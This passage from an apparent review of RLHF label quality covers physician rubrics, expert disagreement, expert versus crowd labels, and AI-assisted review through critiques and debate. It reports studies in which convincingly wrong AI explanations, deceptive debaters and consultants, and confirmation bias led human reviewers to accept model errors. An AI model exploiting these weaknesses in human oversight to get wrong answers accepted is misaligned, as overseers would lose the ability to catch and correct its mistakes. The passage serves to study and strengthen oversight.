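Wang and colleagues also asked labellers to justify each preference in writing. They used a language model to classify 6,618 of these justifications. The model classified 90.1% as mentioning qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as being informative or relevant, 5.9% as mentioning a style such as friendly or persuasive, and 1.4% as mentioning agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their guidance had kept labellers focused on substance.

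The categories make the result look stronger than it is. The 90.1% includes justifications that praised a response for being well written (38.0%), concise (19.7%) or well structured (13.5%), which are also matters of presentation. Only 16.0% mentioned truthfulness.

Labellers' stated reasons may also differ from the real causes of their choices. Labellers had read which qualities should count, so they knew which reasons would be acceptable, and few people would write that they chose a response because it sounded authoritative. They may not know that the tone influenced them. Wu's crowd workers readily justified choices they had never made. Justifications are more useful for checking correctness when they contain something a second person can verify, such as a false sentence from the response and a source that contradicts it.

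### Rubrics written by physicians

When labellers judge whether a response is correct, they rely on what they know. A rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response, lets an expert supply some of that knowledge in advance. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Their work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026).

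Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each one between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a response should not do. A grader, either a physician or a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Suppose a parent asks whether honey will help an eight-month-old's cough. One response confidently says yes. It cites research showing that honey eases children's coughs, recommends half a teaspoon of pasteurised honey at bedtime, suggests a humidifier and lists symptoms that call for a doctor. The other says only that babies under 12 months should not have honey because it can cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness.

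The second response is right. The research on honey concerns older children, and pasteurisation does not reliably destroy the spores that cause botulism. But a labeller who doesn't know this and picks whichever response seems better could easily choose the first, which is more thorough and more sympathetic.

If labellers must first decide whether each response is correct, they have an obvious question to look up: can an eight-month-old baby have honey? A quick search answers it, and they then choose the second response, even if it sounds curt. A labeller who trusts the first response and skips the search will still choose the wrong one.

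With a rubric, the labeller doesn't need to know or look up the rule about honey, only to see what each response recommends.

| Criterion | Points | Confident response | Plain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says not to give honey before 12 months | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Names infant botulism as the reason | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Says when to see a doctor | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests a safe way to ease the cough | +3 | Met | Not met |
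| Recommends honey | −10 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | −1/24 = −4% | 15/24 = 63% |

The result depends on the weights. If the author had forgotten the last criterion and given each of the first four one point, the responses would tie at two points each. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which gives each medical case 30 equally weighted criteria, acknowledges that equal weights don't capture how serious an error is. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, deducts five points for failing one of its safety criteria and only one for failing a formatting criterion. Someone still has to choose the weights, and *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival method, criticises HealthBench for weights that lack a clear rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

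### How far physicians agreed

OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time when they applied HealthBench's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, in which 186 physicians applied 34 widely used criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. But they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on only 35% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.4.

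Stricter screening would hardly have helped, since leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Better prompts might help a little. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when there was no uncertainty, which would raise a 15% chance of a split to about 31%. For example, if a parent had not mentioned their baby's age, one physician might expect the response to ask for it and another might accept a general warning. Uncertainty in medical knowledge itself had no measurable effect. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest depended on the individual case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict.

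Experts may also agree that a criterion is valid but apply it differently. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with the authors on the validity of 93.9% of criteria. This figure doesn't measure whether two experts would give the same response the same marks. *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that vague criteria can lead people to fall back on their overall impression. A specific criterion such as "recommends honey" leaves much less room for this than "gives appropriate advice".

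### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. If the plain response had also recommended an over-the-counter cough medicine, which is unsuitable for a baby, it would still have scored 63%, because no criterion mentions medicines.

How well a rubric works also depends on who writes it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. AI judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the better response about 58% of the time, and the human-written rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The gap may be different for human reviewers. Still, a judge using a poor rubric can do little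 better than guessing, even though the rubric looks as methodical as a good one.

Rubrics written by experts can fail too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to assess AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, both with expert rubrics and by comparing two pieces directly. The researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, and tested which method recovered the intended order. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Comparisons also took less than half the time. Individual judgements were much less reliable than the combined rankings, matching the intended order 66.9% of the time with comparisons and 54.2% with rubrics.

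This result challenges the assumption that a rubric is more rigorous, though it concerns overall quality and not the detection of false statements. Good legal drafting has many qualities that are hard to list in advance but that lawyers can recognise when they compare two drafts. The honey question depends on one fact, which a paediatrician can write into a rubric. A developer could reasonably use a rubric for facts and safety, and a comparison for whatever the rubric doesn't cover.

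The labeller also needs a way to report an error that the rubric missed. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a model scored responses to open-ended legal questions against a rubric, and a human then checked the resulting preference against the same rubric. The researchers kept only the pairs where the two agreed. This removes some of the model's mistakes, but it also discards pairs where the human may have seen a problem the rubric didn't cover. Sending those pairs to a second expert would show which criteria to add.

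## Does help from an AI make human reviewers more accurate?

An AI system can look for errors that a labeller would miss, including ones that no rubric mentions. The two main forms of help are critiques and debates. A critique is a written comment that points out a possible error in a response. For the parent who asked about honey, a critique might quote the recommended half teaspoon and warn that it could give an eight-month-old botulism. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, such as whether honey is safe for the baby, and the labeller decides which is right.

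Both forms depend on an error being easier to confirm than to find. A labeller who has never heard of infant botulism can look it up quickly after reading the critique. But the critique also comes from a language model, so it can be both wrong and persuasive.

### Critiques of summaries

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries of short texts (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques on the screen. They took about as long either way.

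Some summaries contained a deliberate flaw that their writers had tried to make hard to detect. The writers later checked whether labellers had found the flaw and whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
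| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Labellers clearly found more of the planted flaws with AI help, though they still missed more than half. They also made more invalid criticisms, because they wrote more criticisms overall and about the same share were wrong.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried giving labellers critiques while they compared two answers, which is much closer to preference labelling than finding flaws is. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but the model's critiques brought only small gains that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this set-up because detecting an effect took too much labelling. They measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people, which may have hidden some of the benefit. If all five missed a flaw, a labeller who spotted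 it with the model's help would have counted as wrong.

### CriticGPT and false alarms

OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a stronger critic for computer code, by training a version of GPT-4 with RLHF to write critiques (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened only files from a folder called "safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name could also pass this check.

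Training a critic on human preferences requires people who can recognise a good critique, which is hard if they can't find the bug themselves. OpenAI therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them, so that when they compared critiques, they knew of at least one serious problem that a good critique should mention.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code alone. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They missed bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and sometimes because they did not know a particular library. On code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

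However, CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques tended to catch more real problems and raise more false alarms, so OpenAI generated several candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques. A developer can adjust λ to choose how many false alarms to accept in return for catching more bugs, but this can't remove the trade-off.

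Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique could delete its comments, edit them or add their own. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms, and wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors without help. This is good evidence that people can filter an AI critic's output when they have the skills and nearly an hour to do it.

The main tests used only code with known bugs, so they don't show how the critic would affect reviews of correct code. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic flags 80% of those and 25% of the rest. The critic would raise 16 correct warnings and 20 false ones, so a labeller who trusted every warning would reject more good programs than bad ones. The trial also measured the quality of critiques, not whether labellers chose the better of two responses.

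### Debate

A labeller who reads a misleading critique may be unable to tell that it is wrong. In a debate, a second model has an incentive to expose the error, which should help if false claims are easier to refute than to make convincing.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people in the debaters' place, many of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but saw short quotations that the software had verified. After each round, the judge could continue or stop, and received a score at the end:

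score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Raising p from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 points, enough to outweigh the penalty for three more rounds but not four. The penalty stopped judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which the judge heard from a single person who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the judges' errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the errors in consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skilful debaters and consultants might therefore make debate more reliable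 and consultancy less so.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that their prompts did not bring out its full ability. Khan and colleagues had more success with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. The debates therefore gave judges useful information, but a comparison with a single adviser is a better test of whether the opponent helped.

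These judges could rely on verified quotations, which labellers often lack. If two models disagree about a drug interaction and both cite studies, a labeller may be unable to tell whether either describes its study correctly. The 50% consultant is also an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always agreed with it would be right only half the time. A developer's model is usually right more often. If it were right 90% of the time, a judge who reached 84% accuracy through debate would have done better to accept every answer.

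### When the explanation is wrong

Explanations from a model can speed up checking without making it more reliable. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers judged factual claims. Workers who read a language model's explanation were faster than those who read passages from a search system and about as accurate, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong.

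The researchers then showed workers explanations for both sides, much like a one-round debate. This made workers less reliant on wrong explanations, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who had only search results. Adding explanations to search results did not improve accuracy either. Labellers who read only an explanation have to trust the model's account of the evidence, because they can't check it against the source.

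### An earlier success reconsidered

In an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and proposed that, at least on the questions that tested factual knowledge, participants may have answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This is a simpler explanation than the one the experiment seemed to support, which was that people could work out when a model was wrong by questioning it.

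A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without any critical reading. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses on the rest, for an expected score of 65. A model gets 60% right, both on those 30 questions and on the other 70. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72.

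Now suppose a newer model knows all 30 answers that the person knows and still gets 60% of the others right. It scores 72 on its own, so the person adds nothing. Worse, the person has never checked the answers that only the model might know, which are the ones where a developer most needs oversight.

The evidence for this explanation is that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on factual questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. But people may also talk longer when a question is hard, which would produce the pattern even if the conversation helped. The proposed strategy also can't explain the original experiment's other success, on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and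 accuracy on those questions.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues followed the reanalysis with two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the model was right on 75% of them.

In the first experiment, 192 Prolific workers chatted with GPT-3.5 about four questions each. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 British freelancers from Upwork answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots. Half also received a list of questions to research, which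 GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The extended version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), adds a separate group of ten who searched the web without AI help.

| Help | Participants' accuracy | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with GPT-3.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Arguments for both answers, then chat | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then web search | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web search | 73% | 75% |
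| Web search only | 73% | – |

None of the groups beat the model. People who only chatted with it did significantly worse than it did, although chatting improved on their first guesses. Across the whole first experiment, first guesses were about 55% correct. In the second experiment, the research questions brought no overall benefit. Legal, medical and language experts examined the questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

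The ten people who worked without AI were about as accurate as those who had seen GPT-4's answer. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main groups. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so we can't conclude that seeing the answer did harm. The result is still a reason to ask whether labellers gain anything from a model's answer that they wouldn't get from a careful search.

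Participants in the second experiment became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and still more confident after their research. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was correct. One participant had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

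A reviewer can reasonably become more confident in an answer after searching for a contradiction and finding none. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up no contradiction for 90% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Finding no contradiction should raise the reviewer's confidence from 75% to 79%, and finding one should lower it to 50%. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should therefore fall from 75% to about 71% (0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 50%), even though it rises for most of them.

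Instead, 20 minutes of research raised the participants' average confidence in wrong answers. This suggests that they gave too much weight to the supporting evidence they found, although the web may have contained unusually misleading evidence on these 12 problems. Bonuses of $15 for each correct answer in the second half of the study did not stop this.

The first experiment offers some support for showing both sides. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, participants who had read arguments for both answers were more accurate than the others. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and no such benefit appeared for the research questions in the second experiment.

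The extended version also examines 72 conversations in which participants chose correctly although GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced together the answer from them. People may find fewer contradictions in newer models, whose wrong answers are likely to be more consistent.

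Experts may also defer to an AI. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts rarely kept their own answer when an AI judge disagreed, though the judge may sometimes have been right.

### Combining human and AI ratings

A developer can also collect human and AI ratings separately and then combine them. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They used the AI's confidence to choose between its rating and a person's, and the combined ratings were more accurate than either set alone.

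In an invented example, an AI rates 100 claims. It is confident about 80 and gets 76 of those right, but it gets only 11 of the other 20 right, for a total of 87. People who are right 75% of the time on both kinds of claim get 75 right. If the developer uses the AI's ratings for the 80 and people's ratings for the 20, the total is 76 + 15 = 91.

The gain depends on people judging the claims that the AI rates with low confidence more accurately than the AI does. Four errors also remain among the AI's confident ratings, where no person sees them. The developer can estimate how common such errors are by having experts check a random sample of the confident ratings.

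The same researchers found that an AI assistant improved people's accuracy further. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This fits Si and colleagues' results, and suggests that a labelling tool should direct people to the relevant page and let them draw their own conclusion.

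Other research supports caution about having people and AI make decisions together. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, the team tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the team tended to do worse than the AI alone. The studies dated from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since become better than typical labellers at many more tasks.

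### Judging before seeing the AI's comparison

Another way to limit the AI's influence is to delay its help. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did this when collecting labels on whether AI assistants reveal private information in emails and other messages. Each labeller compared two possible messages, marked whether each leaked something sensitive or left out something relevant, chose the better one and explained the choice. Labellers saw an AI-written comparison only after completing these steps.

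The AI's comparison listed the information in each message and the details that appeared in only one. The AI was told not to judge whether a detail was private or relevant. Labellers first formed an opinion without the AI, then could revise their answers after seeing the comparison, for example if they had overlooked a line about a mother's lost job.

This design is sensible because the help points labellers to details they can verify in the messages. However, the study's main results don't compare labels from before and after people saw the comparison, or include a control group that never saw it. The final preferences had a kappa of 0.606, which is fairly high for this kind of work, perhaps partly because everyone who judged a pair could adjust their answers to the same AI summary.

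A developer could measure the effect by saving both sets of answers and checking them against gold labels:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × d

Here a is the share of first answers that are correct, c is the share of wrong answers that labellers correct after seeing the help, and d is the share of right answers that they change to wrong ones. If 70% of first answers are right, and the help leads labellers to correct 30% of their wrong answers and spoil 10% of their right ones, accuracy rises by only two percentage points (9 − 7). If they spoil 15%, it falls by 1.5 points. Counting only the corrections would show a nine-point gain in both cases.

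Having reviewers record their own opinion first may not be enough to prevent this. Recchia and colleagues' participants also did this before they saw GPT-4's answer, but still became more confident in its mistakes. However, they had little knowledge to base their opinions on, while PrivacyAlign's labellers were judging privacy norms they understood.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of AI help should include wrong responses that mislead people working alone. If the errors are obvious, labellers will catch them anyway, and even a poor assistant will appear safe. The planted flaws in OpenAI's experiments met this condition reasonably well. The test should also include correct responses in realistic numbers, so that researchers can count how many of them labellers reject because of false alarms.

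The reviewers should know less than the model, because that is when developers most need the help. Michael and colleagues created this gap by hiding the story from the judges, and Recchia and colleagues did so by choosing specialised questions. The researchers still need gold labels, so they have to use experts or questions with known answers.

Researchers should also compare assisted reviewers with reviewers who have the same amount of time but no AI, and with the AI alone. If reviewers are right 65% of the time alone and 86% with help from an AI that is right 90% of the time, the help raises their accuracy by 21 points, but the developer would get more accurate labels from the AI alone. In 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of this kind had helped human judges do better than consulting a leading model that chose its own answer.

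However, overall accuracy can hide what reviewers contribute. A reviewer who accepts everything from the 90% model is right 90% of the time but catches none of its errors. A reviewer who rejects half of its wrong answers and 8% of its correct ones is right only about 88% of the time, but accepts half as many wrong answers. For advice on drug doses, a developer might reasonably prefer the second reviewer, so a trial should report the false positive rate as well as overall accuracy.

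## Do expert labels produce better models, and are they worth the cost?

Even if experts label more accurately than crowd workers, a developer gains little from paying them unless their labels produce a better model. The cleanest test would be to have both groups label the same pairs of responses, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare the two models on questions with gold labels. Nvidia has published results from a large project that used specialists, but it did not run this comparison.

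*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of chatbot responses, labelled by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair, and they could search the internet but not use language models. The requirements for labellers depended on the subject.

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Extra requirement for labellers |
|---|---|---|
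| General | 18,638 | None |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |

### Two tests for reward models

Nvidia tested its reward models on two collections of gold-labelled pairs. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which the wrong response may differ from the right one by a single word. In one example, the right response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. A reward model scored the two almost equally (4.48 and 4.47), but scored a longer version of the wrong response higher (4.66).

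RM-Bench contains three versions of every response: short, long, and long with headings, bold type and lists. Each prompt therefore gives nine comparisons between a right and a wrong response. In the three "hard" comparisons, the wrong response is longer or has more formatting. One of the best reward models of 2024 chose correctly in 46.6% of these, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on only some attempts. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, their style gives little indication of which is correct. Tan and colleagues think such pairs are too hard for crowd workers to judge reliably in the time they usually have.

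Both tests are still in use. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists results on them for newer models acting as judges, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Where the ten points came from

Nvidia's best conventional reward models, which give each response only a score, reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, though a different model achieved each result. The best reward models in the papers that introduced these benchmarks scored 70.1% and 64.3%, about ten points lower on each. The table shows Nvidia's results from training the same starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, on different labels.

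| Training labels | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard comparisons | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and code | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| General only | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| STEM only | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |

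The highest RM-Bench score in the table came from the multilingual pairs, whose labellers needed fluency in a language and not a degree.

The last row shows how much of the gain came without new labels. Labellers for Nvidia's 2024 dataset did not need a degree, yet a reward model trained on it scored 7.2 points above the earlier best on RM-Bench and 4.3 points above it on JudgeBench. Much of this probably came from the starting model, since the earlier leader on RM-Bench had only 8 billion parameters. The new data added 5.1 points on each test, but the prompts, responses, number of pairs and labellers had all changed, and any of these could explain the improvement.

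The reward model trained on STEM labels scored 1.3 points higher on RM-Bench than the one trained on general labels, and 0.8 points lower on JudgeBench, a difference of three pairs out of 350. The degree-holders' labels therefore gave no clear advantage in accuracy. They did match the general labels with about a quarter as many pairs, which would be a large saving if each specialist label improved the model more. But a reward model may learn most of what it can from the first few thousand pairs, whoever labels them. Nvidia could have tested which explanation is right by training on a random quarter of the general pairs.

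The reward model trained only on software engineers' labels chose correctly in 94.0% of RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the right response has the advantage in style, but in just 52.2% of the hard ones. On JudgeBench's coding questions it scored 54.8%, or 23 out of 42. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because the instructions told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while both tests count only whether the code works. Considering style makes sense if programmers have to maintain the code, but a developer who wants experts to catch bugs should ask about bugs separately. Otherwise, the reward model may learn to prefer well-commented programs that fail.

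Changing the reward model can matter as much as changing the labels. Nvidia also trained a model that writes a critique of a response before scoring it. With one critique per response, the best versions reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, higher than any of the conventional reward models. The same kind of model trained on the 2024 labels reached 81.7% and 72.0%, so the newer data added only 2.5 and 3.1 points. Models that write critiques need more than 100 times as much computation per response as conventional ones.

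### A kappa that random clicking could match

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, but Nvidia calculated it after removing many of the disagreements, so it doesn't show that labellers agreed very closely, as a kappa that high normally would.

Labellers rated each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. As with its 2024 dataset, Nvidia kept only the three labels closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart.

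Suppose every labeller clicked at random. With three labels per pair, about 28% of pairs would pass this filter, and their kappa would be about 0.83. With five labels per pair, every pair would pass, because at least three of the five labels would favour the same response, and labels on the same side can't be more than two points apart. Kappa would then be close to 0.9.

Nvidia's labellers were clearly not clicking at random, since the 2024 labels had a kappa of 0.489 before any filtering. Wang and colleagues report that filtering alone raised it to 0.843, but the filtered figure is very weak evidence of how careful the labellers were, and it can't show that specialists agree more than other people. The STEM and general parts have almost the same kappa (0.894 and 0.896).

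A developer who wants to compare two groups of labellers should use the raw agreement, and preferably a set of gold labels too.

### From a better reward model to a better chatbot

Nvidia also used three of its reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B with RLHF. It then tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. An AI judge compares a model's responses to these prompts with another model's.

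| Reward model used | Its RM-Bench score | Arena-Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 62.4 |
| Trained on general, STEM and code labels | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Trained on multilingual labels | 82.4% | 69.8 |
| Nvidia's 2024 reward model | 70.7% | 80.7 |

Of the three reward models, the one with the best RM-Bench score produced the smallest improvement. Liu and colleagues had found that RM-Bench scores correlate strongly with how well the trained language models perform. Three models are too few to overturn that finding, but a developer can't assume that a higher test score will produce a better chatbot.

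Length may explain some of the difference. When both responses were short, the reward model trained on general, STEM and code labels scored the right one higher 84.6% of the time. This fell to 59.8% when the wrong response was long and the right one short. For the multilingual reward model, it fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Training with the general, STEM and code reward model probably produced longer responses. If Arena-Hard's AI judge also favours length, it would score those responses higher whether or not they were more accurate. To find out whether they were, Nvidia would have needed to measure how often each trained model was right.

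### What careful checking achieves without experts

Developers can also improve labels by checking ordinary labellers' work more thoroughly. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings from about 1,000 people in the United States. These labellers had no coding expertise, so Nvidia removed prompts that contained code.

Nvidia's earlier HelpSteer dataset used one labeller per response. For HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed widely. At least two reviewers then checked each rating. Nvidia and its supplier discarded about half of all ratings.

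The resulting 10,681 pairs trained a much better reward model. On RewardBench, an older test, Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, 66.1% after training on HelpSteer, and 73.9% after training on Anthropic's 2022 labels, a set about 15 times as large. The checking doesn't explain all of the improvement, because HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger and more varied models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also reports that the right and wrong answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions are formatted differently, so a reward model can tell them apart from the formatting alone. Even so, a gap of more than 20 points between two datasets from the same company suggests that a developer should tighten its checks before it pays for annotators with degrees.

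### Errors that more labels can fix

Whether a developer should buy more labels or better ones depends on the kind of error. Suppose that labellers choose the better response with probability a, and that their mistakes are random. If p is the share of pairs in which response A is truly better, the share of labels that favour A is:

q = (1 − a) + p × (2a − 1)

To recover p, the developer must divide by (2a − 1), which also magnifies the statistical noise. The number of labels needed for a given precision is therefore roughly proportional to 1 / (2a − 1)² when the labels are fairly evenly split. The value of (2a − 1)² is 0.81 for an expert who is right 95% of the time and 0.16 for a crowd worker who is right 70% of the time, so one expert label is worth about five crowd labels. If an expert label costs ten times as much as a crowd label, crowd labels give more precision for the same money.

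The calculation fails when labellers share a mistake. If a confident tone leads 65% of crowd workers to choose the wrong response, a is 0.35 on those pairs, and collecting more labels only reinforces the mistake, as it does with majority voting. The developer needs labellers who don't make that mistake, whatever they cost.

It is often hard to tell which kind of error a dataset contains. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small reward model trained on Anthropic's 2022 labels. The model scored the rejected response higher in 43% of the training pairs before training on this dataset, and still did so in 26% afterwards.

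Revel and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo assess the same responses. Its choices matched the human labels on 86% of the pairs where the reward model's scores had matched them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the scores had conflicted with them both times. The researchers conclude that noisy labels explain part of the mismatch. That is plausible, since two separately trained models disagreed with many of the same labels. But language models can make the same mistakes about what is helpful, so this doesn't establish that the people were wrong. A developer could use such conflicts to choose which labels an expert should check, instead of deleting the labels or replacing them with the model's choices.

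### Learning whom to trust

A developer who knows which labeller gave each label may be able to work out who is reliable during training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, tested this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce labels directly. The method gives each labeller a reliability, β, between 0 and 1:

P(label = y) = β × P(model chooses y) + (1 − β) / K

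Here K is the number of possible labels. The formula assumes that a labeller gives the model's answer with probability β and otherwise guesses. Training adjusts the model and each labeller's β together. If a labeller's choices look random, their β falls and their choices have little influence. The method needs no gold labels and works even when each item has only one label, in which case a majority vote or the Dawid-Skene method has nothing to combine.

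The researchers tested the method on real crowd labels. One of the tests, on whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, used the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter model trained with the method reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% when training treated all workers as equally reliable. With all the labels, the method reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid-Skene and 84.9% for majority voting.

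Choosing the best and worst workers created an unusually large gap in quality, which helped the method. The method made almost no difference on a set of emotion labels from trained labellers of similar quality. A developer that has already screened its labellers well should expect a small gain at most.

In another experiment, three simulated labellers each labelled a different third of a set of two-choice questions. One was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Ordinary training on these labels produced a model that was right 26.3% of the time, far worse than guessing. With REALM, the model reached 76.5%, close to the 77.8% it achieved with correct labels. REALM may have worked because the model could already answer many of the questions correctly before training, so its predictions agreed most with the reliable labeller's choices.

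This is encouraging for a developer with one good labeller among several bad ones, but preference labels pose a harder problem. REALM estimated the good labeller's reliability at only 0.28 in this experiment, because reliability is hard to determine when there are only two options, as there usually are with preference labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested classification and multiple-choice answers, not preference pairs, and their largest model had 780 million parameters.

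They also did not test what happens when every labeller makes the same mistake. The basic method gives each labeller a single reliability score for all questions, so someone who judges birthday messages well and drug doses badly would get a score in between. A version with a separate score for each task does better, provided the developer knows which task each question belongs to. But neither version, nor the Dawid-Skene method, can detect a wrong answer that every labeller accepts.

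### Replacing people with AI feedback

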